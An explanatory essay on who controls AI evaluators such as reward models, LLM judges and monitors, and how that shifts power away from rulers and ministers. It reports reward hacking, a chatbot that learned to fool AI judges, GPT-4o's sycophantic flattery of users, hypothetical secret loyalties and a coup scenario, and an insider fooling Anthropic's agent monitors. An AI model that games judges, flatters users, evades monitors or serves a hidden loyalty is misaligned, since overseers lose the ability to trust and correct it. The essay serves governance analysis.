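# Power held by those who build the AI assistants used to evaluate other AI systems

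## What are AI evaluators, and why would a ruler need them?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges the work or conduct of people or other AI systems. It may score an essay, rank job applicants, criticise a computer program, flag an odd payment or audit another AI system. Companies that develop AI rely heavily on evaluators because their AI systems now produce far more work than their staff can read. A government or army that handed its work to AI systems would also have too few people to check it. Its ruler would then face an old political problem, because a ruler who cannot look at everything has to rely on what others report about most of it.

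The ruler in that sentence is one example of a principal, the person or body on whose behalf others work and who has the formal right to decide. An official, a chief executive or an agency can also be a principal. A lieutenant is a trusted human subordinate who carries out, watches over or judges work for the principal. A builder is anyone who trains, instructs, configures or maintains an evaluator. The builders of one evaluator may never meet. A model builder trains the underlying model, while a tool builder writes the prompt (standing instructions in ordinary language), the criteria and the code around it. Suppose a ministry rents a commercial model and pays two contractors to write the instructions the model uses to judge benefit claims. The ministry then depends on both the company that trained the model and the two contractors.

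Someone can have the formal right to make a decision without having what economists call real authority, which is effective control over the decision and comes from holding the relevant information. If a minister signs whatever her chief of staff puts on her desk, she has the formal right to decide, but the chief of staff has most of the real authority.

### The main kinds of evaluator

A reward model is an evaluator whose scores are used to train another AI system. Suppose a firm is training a chatbot to answer complaints about late parcels. The chatbot drafts several replies, the reward model gives each one a score, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that it produces more replies like the high-scoring ones. After many thousands of rounds, the chatbot's behavior largely follows the reward model's scoring, including its quirks. If the reward model happens to give long apologies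 high scores, customers will get long apologies, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, instructed to grade or compare pieces of work. A teacher could set one up by giving the model a marking scheme and thirty essays. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models do much the same job as tools that only measure quality, including LLM judges, since both take in generated text and return a verdict on how good it is. The main difference is that a reward model's verdict changes the system being judged, while a measurement only informs people about it. Gehrmann also notes that a reward model has to capture the policies of the organisation that will use it, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse. Such a model works poorly for other organisations because it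 contains its developer's rules.

A critic writes objections instead of giving a mark. Given a rental contract, for example, it might point out that clause 9 lets the landlord enter without notice. A monitor watches conduct as it happens, as a bank's fraud software does when it holds a suspicious card payment. An auditing agent investigates another AI system over many steps. Before a shop puts a chatbot on its website, for instance, the agent might pose as several hundred customers, try to get the chatbot to promise refunds the shop doesn't give, and report which tricks worked.

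All of these can serve what researchers call scalable oversight, which means methods that let a weaker or busier overseer supervise AI systems whose work the overseer could not check unaided. These methods usually shrink the human's task. Few tenants could draft a sound contract, but most can read clause 9 once a critic has pointed to it. More staff with the same skills would also help an overseer who lacks time, but not one who lacks skill. Scalable oversight tries to address both problems by using AI assistants, which somebody has to build.

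### What lieutenants did, and what it cost the ruler

Before software could do this work, principals relied on people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It starts from the observation that even dictators depend on others. They need soldiers for the army, civil servants for the administration and workers for the economy. This dependence spreads power through a society even if the ruler doesn't want it to.

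Most lieutenants carry out orders, and they have power over the ruler because they can refuse, or do the job slowly and badly. Forethought counts human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders among the crucial historical checks on power. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that a head of state who wants to strip away checks and balances can seldom do so brazenly, because human supporters want an ideology and a plausible justification to rally behind. Officers who have already taken power still need people to cooperate. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the country could not run well without the people who had stopped cooperating, and the military eventually handed power to a more democratic government.

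Lieutenants also have power through what they report, and this power is harder to see because a ruler rarely notices when a report is missing. According to Davidson's summary of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, a military coup succeeds when the armed forces come to expect that it will. Plotters therefore take the radio station and announce a believable victory, or they call the senior commanders together and declare that everyone present has already agreed, and nobody objects. Each commander may dislike the plan but keep quiet because he doesn't know what the others think. Davidson reckons that a tenth of an army could be enough. If this is right, a ruler's survival depends on what officers believe about each other, which he learns mainly from the officers themselves.

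Lieutenants also judge things for a ruler, and this is the part of their job that AI evaluators replace most directly. They judge which colonel deserves promotion, whether the governor's harvest figures are plausible, and which of two engineers has designed the safer bridge. A ruler delegates these questions because he lacks the time or expertise to answer them, so he will also struggle to tell a good verdict from a bad one. The lieutenant who judges also gains a following, because people whose careers depend on his opinion learn to work for his approval.

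### How many reviewers 30,000 agents would need

A ruler who replaces his workforce with AI systems but relies on people to evaluate their work will soon have too few evaluators. The clearest public figures on the scale of AI work come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post about how much of its research AI performs and how well it can oversee its AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision. Soni's Reuters report on the post, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, says that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic counted the agents itself, though it plans to let outside assessors working inside the company monitor such metrics.

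Now suppose that each agent finishes one piece of work an hour and that a person needs ten minutes to review a piece. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. The reviewers who must be at work at any moment are then:

agents × pieces per hour × share of pieces sent to humans × hours per review

If humans review everything, the work takes 30,000 × 1 × 1 × 1/6, or 5,000 people. It takes fewer if an evaluator looks at each piece first and passes only some to a human for a decision, which is called escalation.

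| Share escalated | Pieces sent to humans each hour | Reviewers at work at all times | Pieces each hour that no human opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 500 | 27,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 50 | 29,700 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 5 | 29,970 |

Agents work through the night, so keeping 5,000 reviewers on duty at all times would take about 21,000 people working forty-hour weeks. Anthropic's entire staff is somewhat more than 3,500, according to Inc. Russia. If the evaluator escalated 1% of cases, 50 reviewers on duty would be enough, which means employing about 210 people, the size of a department. But as the last column shows, the evaluator's verdict would then be final in 29,700 cases an hour, and the evaluator would also choose the 300 cases that people review.

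The assumptions could be well off in either direction without changing the general picture, and Anthropic's staff are already short of time to review what their AI produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review of code had become the constraint there. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, writes that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for a human. (Inc. Russia describes the 80% as a share of all session time, which would be a much stronger claim.) Inc. Russia also reports that by August, agents were working six hours for every human hour, and even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day just to read what their own agents produced. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes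 one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If they did the work of 100,000, each person would be responsible for the output of a thousand workers and would have about 29 seconds of an eight-hour day to check each one's work.

Anthropic's monitoring is also an example of escalation in practice, although it looks for misbehaviour and does not grade the quality of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an online monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the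 flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. If both reports describe the same stage, the system reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and people see one in every million or two. Serious misbehaviour is presumably rarer than mediocre work, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but an escalation rate of 1% looks very high by comparison. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

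### Removal or relocation?

One view, the removal thesis, is that a ruler stops depending on people when the 5,000 reviewers, and the workers whose output they would have checked, are no longer there. Forethought's study is the fullest source for this view. It concerns AI systems much more capable than those of 2025. These systems outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and public administration, and can run robots able to replace soldiers.

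The argument is that power has been spread out because leaders needed many people, each with a conscience, interests and a limit to what they would tolerate. An AI workforce can do the same work while being, in Forethought's phrase, "singularly loyal" to one person. The leader no longer has to earn or keep allegiance. He can drop the justifications that a human coalition demands, and after a coup he could replace even the allies who helped him. A coup wouldn't require full automation, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the other forces stayed out of it.

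Forethought does not expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, and it predicts pressure to make them follow the law. It worries that leaders will get loyal systems anyway, because they have both the motive and the authority to push for them. It is hard to specify how an AI system should behave when authorities disagree about the law, and in a war few people will delay deployment to settle the question. In one of the study's scenarios, a military buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear ruling on which comes first.

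The removal thesis is that lieutenants had power because they could refuse, slant their reports or change sides, and that a ruler who can use machines for both the work and the judging no longer needs people with that power. A few technicians may remain, but a ruler can watch, pay and replace them far more easily than an officer corps.

According to the relocation thesis, most of this is true of soldiers and clerks, but the ruler still depends on people. A ruler who cannot check 30,000 agents has to trust the evaluator that checks them. He cannot check the evaluator by reading all its verdicts, because he would then have to check the agents himself, so he has to trust its builders. He once divided his trust among thousands of lieutenants, who had rival ambitions and might inform on each other, but now he places it in a small staff whose choices affect every verdict at once.

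Forethought's own study contains some of the evidence for relocation. It suggests that a head of state might ask AI advisers whether the military's AI systems are loyal enough to back a coup. The ruler would then be putting a spy chief's question to an evaluator that somebody built. Forethought also thinks that leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to give an AI system a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. In the study's longest scenario, the head of a government AI project does this, and when the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House on the project head's orders. The scenario is fictional, so it shows only that Forethought considers such an outcome coherent.

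Inc. Russia reports that an Anthropic design team used to write short texts for the company's website and greetings for its chatbot. In the spring of 2026, the team handed that writing to AI and began writing evaluation tests and prompts for the model. This is a small hint of the power evaluators can have, because the team now sets the terms on which an AI system does the writing.

Human judges also disagree with each other, which helps a ruler who wants to know when a question is open. Gehrmann had several language models judge whether news summaries were faithful to their source articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed 73% of the time. Yet both models did worse than an older model trained specifically for the task. This is one task with models from 2025, and Gehrmann acknowledges that quirks in the human labels may explain part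 of the gap. But those two models came from rival companies, and a ruler who relied on 30,000 copies of a single evaluator would have even less disagreement to learn from.

Under both theses, the ruler is left with a small group of technicians, but the theses differ on what that group can do to him. The removal thesis is close to right if he can replace the technicians or have them check one another. Otherwise, he has exchanged many lieutenants for a few whose work he probably understands less well.

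## Which choices in building an evaluator decide its verdicts?

A small technical staff has more power over a ruler when more of an evaluator's verdicts depend on the staff's own choices. The ministry described earlier rents a commercial model and pays two contractors to write its instructions. Suppose AI agents now draft its decisions on benefit claims, and the minister wants an evaluator to judge the drafts because her officials can read only a few of them. Somebody has to pick the model, write the criteria, collect examples of good and bad drafts, perhaps train the model on them, and write the prompt. Somebody also has to combine several scores into one, set a pass mark, decide which drafts a person should see, choose what records to keep, and change any of this when it stops working. The minister will probably hear about only two or three of these choices.

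### The base model

A tool builder may choose a judge model for its price, speed and reputation, but the choice also affects which models get good marks, because LLM judges tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges saw only the free-text answers and marked each one right or wrong without an answer key.

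Measuring resemblance takes some care. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing else in common, so plain agreement makes any two good models look alike. The researchers therefore took out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

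Two unrelated models score zero, and the score rises as they make more of the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues found that a judge's marks correlated with its similarity to the model it was marking, at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation is not bias, since good models deserve high marks and also resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65, with the three largest judges at 0.45 or below. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was better, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

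These were models from 2024 answering exam questions, so the size of the effect on benefit claims is unknown. But a minister comparing two suppliers' agents would have seen the worse one ahead by four points. She can find the evaluator's model name on the invoice, but to detect its bias she would need a set of cases with known answers, and if she had those for most of her work, she would have little need for the evaluator.

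### Criteria and labelled examples

The criteria are the easiest part for a principal to inspect, because they are usually a page or two of ordinary prose. They matter most when the builder relies on the prompt alone. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured a judge's agreement with a stronger reference judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Adding criteria written for each question raised the untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After the researchers trained the same judge on examples, adding the criteria raised its agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7. Presumably the judge had already learned most of what was in the criteria from the examples.

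A minister who approves the criteria can therefore miss where much of their meaning comes from. The criterion "well supported by the evidence" sounds fine to everyone, but its meaning for a claimant who has lost her payslips depends on which drafts somebody marked as well supported.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described this work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early account of how to train a chatbot with a reward model. It hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Any two of them agreed 72.6% of the time, so the label for over a quarter of comparisons could depend on which contractor made it. For an earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*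 (2019), researchers gave labellers instructions and about 100 comparisons. The paper noted that many pairs, especially similar ones, had no clear right answer. The taste of a few researchers can therefore shape tens of thousands of labels.

Builders may train a model on a ranking of values that differs from their own. During training, OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared more about those. Someone who saw only the final evaluation would not have guessed that the training ranking was different. The researchers disclosed the difference and explained that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

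Someone could ask for proof that the evaluator agrees with human judges, and would probably get it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns about this kind of proof. If the same people supply the labels and check the model, good results show that it has learned their habits, but not that those habits match what anyone wanted.

### When one model writes the examples and marks the work

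Human labels are slow and expensive, so builders now have AI models write much of the training text and many of the labels. Gehrmann complains that researchers give little attention to which automatic metrics produce the data used to train reward models. One reason this matters is a bias called preference leakage, in which a model and related models tend to score a system too generously if it was trained on text the model wrote.

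Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each one's answers. The three large models then judged contests between these trained copies, or "students". Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student as the winner in 60% of contests, while Gemini picks that student in 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The leakage score for the two judges is the average of this excess and Gemini's excess for its own student.

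For GPT-4o and Gemini with the smaller student model, the score depended on how closely the model that wrote the training text was related to the judge:

| Relation between the writer of the training text and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| One model descended from the other | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

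The bias nearly vanished between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, at −0.1% for one student model and 1.7% for the other. The bias was smallest for mathematics and other questions with a definite answer, and larger for writing and programming. Benefit decisions would probably fall in between, depending on how much discretion the rules leave.

Asking the judges doesn't reveal the leakage either. When Li and colleagues asked them to pick out their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing. But a simple classifier trained to identify which of the three large models had taught a student was right 82% of the time, so the answers do carry a trace of the teacher. Much of that trace is style. For the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%.

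In a separate test against human verdicts, recalibrating the judge on held-out examples cut a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing its prompt didn't help. So a principal could remove much of the bias if she knew about it and had human-labelled examples for calibration. She would also need to know which model wrote her agents' training text, and most companies don't disclose that.

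### From labels to scores

A reward model turns labelled comparisons into numbers. For two answers A and B to the same request, it predicts the probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%.

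At the start the scores are more or less arbitrary. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Suppose a labeller preferred answer A to answer B. If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31. If it scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes A's score up and B's down. The formula has no term for truth, law or the minister's wishes, so these affect the scores only as far as they affected the labels. If labellers tended to pick longer answers because they looked more thorough, the model reduces its loss by scoring longer answers higher.

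The formula also uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change its predictions. The builder therefore has to choose where zero is. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* set zero at the average score of answers written by its labellers. A minister who hears that a draft scored 1.4 can't interpret the score without knowing what zero means.

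### How a preference spreads

When the reward model's scores train another system, a slight preference in the scores can become a strong tendency in that system. OpenAI's 2022 method rewarded the chatbot for high scores and penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. Ideally, training under that trade-off multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of two answers, relative to the other, by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores.

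If a reward model gives answers an extra 0.2 points for opening with an apology, with everything else equal and β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that opening by e², or about 7.4. If one answer in ten opened that way before training, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 7.4 to 9, so 45% of answers now open with an apology. Real training doesn't reach this ideal result, and other differences between answers also affect the outcome. But a labeller comparing two answers side by side could easily overlook a preference of this size, because a person would still pick the other answer 45% of the time.

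Every system trained on the same reward model is pushed toward the same habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows that these habits can also spread to systems that were never trained on that reward model. OpenAI had trained its models with a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. The company found that in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

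During training, "goblin" and other creature words became more common under the Nerdy personality and, by nearly the same proportion, without it. OpenAI suspects a loop in which its models' answers became training text for later models. It had noticed the word "goblin" in November 2025 but found the cause only after several more releases. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and staff had to add an instruction to the company's coding tool to suppress the word.

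This quirk was harmless and unusually easy to find, because a computer can count the word "goblin" and users found it funny enough to share. A slight leniency towards one contractor's invoices could spread in the same way without anyone posting about it.

### Judges that think before they score

Builders also decide whether the evaluator reasons in writing before it gives a score. Written reasoning takes more computation. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a judge trained to think briefly used about 43 tokens (words or pieces of words) per verdict and reached 79.9 on the agreement scale, while one trained to think at length used 982 and reached 89.3.

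The study mainly examined what happens when such judges train other systems. The researchers treated one large model as the reference judge and used its verdicts on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges, some reasoning and some not. Each small judge then trained three chatbots. By the end, the non-reasoning judges were giving most of their chatbots the top score of 9, while the reference judge was marking those chatbots lower and lower. A larger non-reasoning judge delayed this reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

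With reasoning judges, the chatbots' scores rose under the reference judge too. But when the researchers read the answers of one chatbot, they found that it wrote in a way that fooled AI judges in general, including the reference judge. On a public creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, it beat the baseline system about 90% of the time, though it was a small model that should not have ranked near the top. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, but it still failed to catch the trick.

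A busy principal would probably not have noticed. She might have tested the small judges before using them, but the non-reasoning ones had agreed with the reference judge nearly as often as the reasoning ones. If she had asked a stronger AI judge for a second opinion, it would have praised the results. Reading the chatbot's answers worked in this experiment, but she had bought the evaluator so that she wouldn't have to read them.

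### The prompt

A tool builder can change the prompt in minutes, without any training. OpenAI's goblin instruction was one such change. Small details of the set-up also matter, such as which of two answers the judge sees first. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted a verdict as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, three models scored between 28% and 41% before the researchers trained them as judges.

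Running each comparison in both orders catches these reversals but doubles the cost, and the builder decides whether to pay it. The minister could ask to read the prompt, but she would find it harder to learn that the ministry's prompt was different last Tuesday, or that one supplier's drafts always come first.

### Adding up the scores

Most evaluators judge several qualities and combine the results. Suppose the ministry's evaluator scores drafts for legal accuracy and for clarity, and two agents have drafted decisions on the same claim.

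| Draft | Legal accuracy | Clarity | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

With the same drafts and the same individual scores, draft A wins if accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and the other criterion 0.3, but draft B wins if the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If w is the weight on accuracy, A's lead is 0.6w − 0.4, so the verdict changes when w passes two thirds. A minister who has said that accuracy matters most would accept both sets of weights as fair readings of what she said.

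The weights decide the verdict only when each draft is better on one count, which is when a principal's own judgement would have mattered. Adding the scores is also a choice. If the builder instead judges each draft by its worst score, B wins by 0.7 to 0.4 whatever the weights. To find out how much these choices matter, the minister would have to rerun a few thousand old cases with different settings and count how many verdicts change.

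A change in how reward signals are weighted can quickly affect many people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested separately.

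OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

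OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The case is useful because the builders meant no harm and could see every weight, but didn't foresee the result.

### Pass marks and escalation

Scores have no consequences until someone sets a pass mark. With the ministry's weights at 0.7 and 0.3, both drafts pass at a mark of 0.72, only A passes at 0.74, and neither passes at 0.76. If the pass rate in the minister's monthly report rises from 88% to 94%, the agents may have improved, or a contractor may have lowered the pass mark by 0.02.

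Some tests have no pass mark. Before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had tests that could block a release, mostly for direct harm by malicious users. It also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those tests more to track progress over time. In March 2025 it could truthfully have said that it tested its models for deception, and a listener might have assumed that a bad result would stop a launch. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published principles explicitly discouraged the behaviour and staff had discussed the risk for a while. After the episode, the company promised to let problems of this kind block a release.

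The builder also writes the rule for escalating cases to an official. Suppose the ministry's evaluator escalates a comparison whenever the two totals are within 0.05 of each other. Drafts A and B then go to the official under either set of weights, so the weights matter much less. With a threshold of 0.01, the official doesn't see the drafts under either set, and the contractor's choice of weights settles the claim. Such a rule also escalates only the cases with close scores. If the evaluator scores the wrong draft much higher, no official sees the case unless the builder has arranged for officials to review some cases picked at random.

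Even when a doubt reaches a person, its form matters. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the new model felt slightly off, but it had done well on automated tests, and a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company went ahead and later called this the wrong decision. The people who made the decision had the formal right to do so and had heard the objection, but they were weighing testers' impressions against numerical evidence.

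### Records and updates

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had kept answers from training. It compared answers that contained the word with answers to the same task that didn't, and saw which reward had favoured the ones with the word. If the ministry's contractors store only the final verdict on each draft, nobody can later find out what other weights would have done, or which version of the prompt was in use in June. A contractor may make this routine choice to save on storage, and the minister will discover it only when she asks for the missing records.

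An evaluator also gets worse at judging as newer, stronger models replace the ones it learned from. Singh and colleagues trained nine judges of mathematical answers by applying three training methods to each of three models. The judges learned from the answers of weaker, mostly older models, which solved about a quarter of the problems. When tested on answers from stronger, mostly newer models, which solved nearly half, all nine judges did worse, by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points.

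Age explains only part of this drop. The same three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points even before they were trained as judges, so a strong model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. The gain from retraining is better evidence that judges need updating. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on such answers than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. New questions also lowered scores. The best judge scored 81% on new answers to problems from its training and 71% on problems it had not seen. The study covers only mathematics, where researchers can check which answers are correct. A ministry whose agents improve every few months and whose benefit rules change every year would face both stronger answers and new questions without an answer key.

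The model underlying an evaluator can also change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and didn't announce the sycophantic one in advance because it expected users to find the changes subtle. A tool builder can sometimes avoid surprises by using a fixed version, but only while the model builder keeps offering it. Li and colleagues had to use Gemini 2.0 as the judge in a follow-up experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. If a ministry's model were withdrawn, its verdicts on the same kinds of claims would change, and it would probably ask the two contractors to collect fresh labels, adjust the prompt and reset the pass mark.

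## Who builds evaluators today, and how many people can alter them?

The minister could call in the ministry's two contractors and ask what they had changed this month. She couldn't do that with the people who trained the model she rents, because they work for a company with many other customers. She probably wouldn't know who tested the model before its release. The contractors, trainers and testers control different things and answer to different people.

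| Group | What it controls | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training and model-behaviour teams in AI companies, which turn a raw language model into an assistant | Reward models, labels, the assistant's character and its standing instructions | The company's executives |
| Alignment-auditing and risk teams in AI companies, which look for dangerous abilities or unintended aims | Tests before release, and monitors on AI agents inside the company | The same executives, who decide on the release |
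| Government institutes | Their own tests, and what they tell the government | Ministers; developers can also withhold a model |
| Non-profit testers | Their own tests and conclusions | Their directors; developers can also withhold a model |
| Commercial testing contractors | The tests a customer pays for | The customer |
| Authors of open-source auditing tools | The code, prompts and scoring criteria of the official version | Anyone, in their own copy |

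An executive's right to overrule a team gives him less control than it appears to. He can cancel a release in one meeting, but he can't reverse a change to a reward model unless he knows about it, and he would usually hear about it from the team that made it.

### Inside the AI companies

Published headcounts for teams that build evaluators are scarce. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI broke up a team it had formed in September 2024 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The team's job was to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so its size is little evidence of who trains reward models, though it hints at how few people may be given a very broad job.

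Outsiders can't always tell whether a team still exists. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. In August, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and the newspaper didn't withdraw its report. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

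OpenAI had also moved its safety staff into its research organisation that July. The company reasoned that the staff would have a say in a model from the start, instead of inspecting it just before launch. Critics replied, according to TNW, that a safety team inside research has less independence. Both points seem partly right. Testers who sit beside the engineers learn of problems earlier, but they also share a boss with the people whose work they judge.

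There is a little evidence on what one insider can do to an evaluator. METR, a non-profit that studies AI agents, writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and disabled or fooled the company's agent monitors with modest effort. Monitoring the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately, according to the report.

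### Testers outside the companies

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It had about 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, while its American counterpart gets $10 million. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it works under ministers. It designs its own tests but cannot approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out.

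Developers also decide which models the institute can test. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. By September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government responded that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

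Ministers can overrule the institute, which tests AI systems, but they also depend on it to understand AI. The government notice *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) announced a second job in Downing Street for the institute's chief technology officer, with a direct line to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that she later became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

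At the end of November 2026 the AI Security Institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which had briefed him on the growing risks. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham warns that AI development may soon involve little or no human work, a view he drew from conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. He has the formal right to reject the institute's advice, but the other people he consulted, who could offer a second opinion, ran companies whose models the institute tests.

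METR's website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a significant amount of free model use. Its founder, Barnes, writes that it must compete with those companies for staff.

METR's agreements with AI companies determine what it may publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. None of the four had the right to approve the public report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But a company could silently leave the project any time before it approved the use of its private information. It could also remove that information from the report, and METR mentioned a removal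 only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR admits that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies its work depends on. It stands by its conclusions. Because METR disclosed this, readers can allow for some of it, but they still can't tell how the report would have read if a company had had less say over its own information.

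Customers can limit a commercial contractor's power by hiring another firm, but a customer such as the minister may not know which results should make her do so. Open-source tools at least let her staff read the instructions. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model to probe another through many conversations and a judge model to score the transcripts. A ministry can rewrite the scoring criteria in its own copy. If it keeps the defaults, Petri's developers, who have never visited its benefits office, decide what counts as bad conduct there.

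### Who writes the test and who runs it

A tester can write every question in a test and still need someone else's permission to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what a test measures, which harms count, which metrics and automated scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. Infrastructure authority is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models, and over the terms on which other people get them.

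People can also contribute to the design without much control over it. They may supply tasks, data or translations within rules that someone else has set. The ministry's officials, for example, explain benefit law to the contractors who write the criteria.

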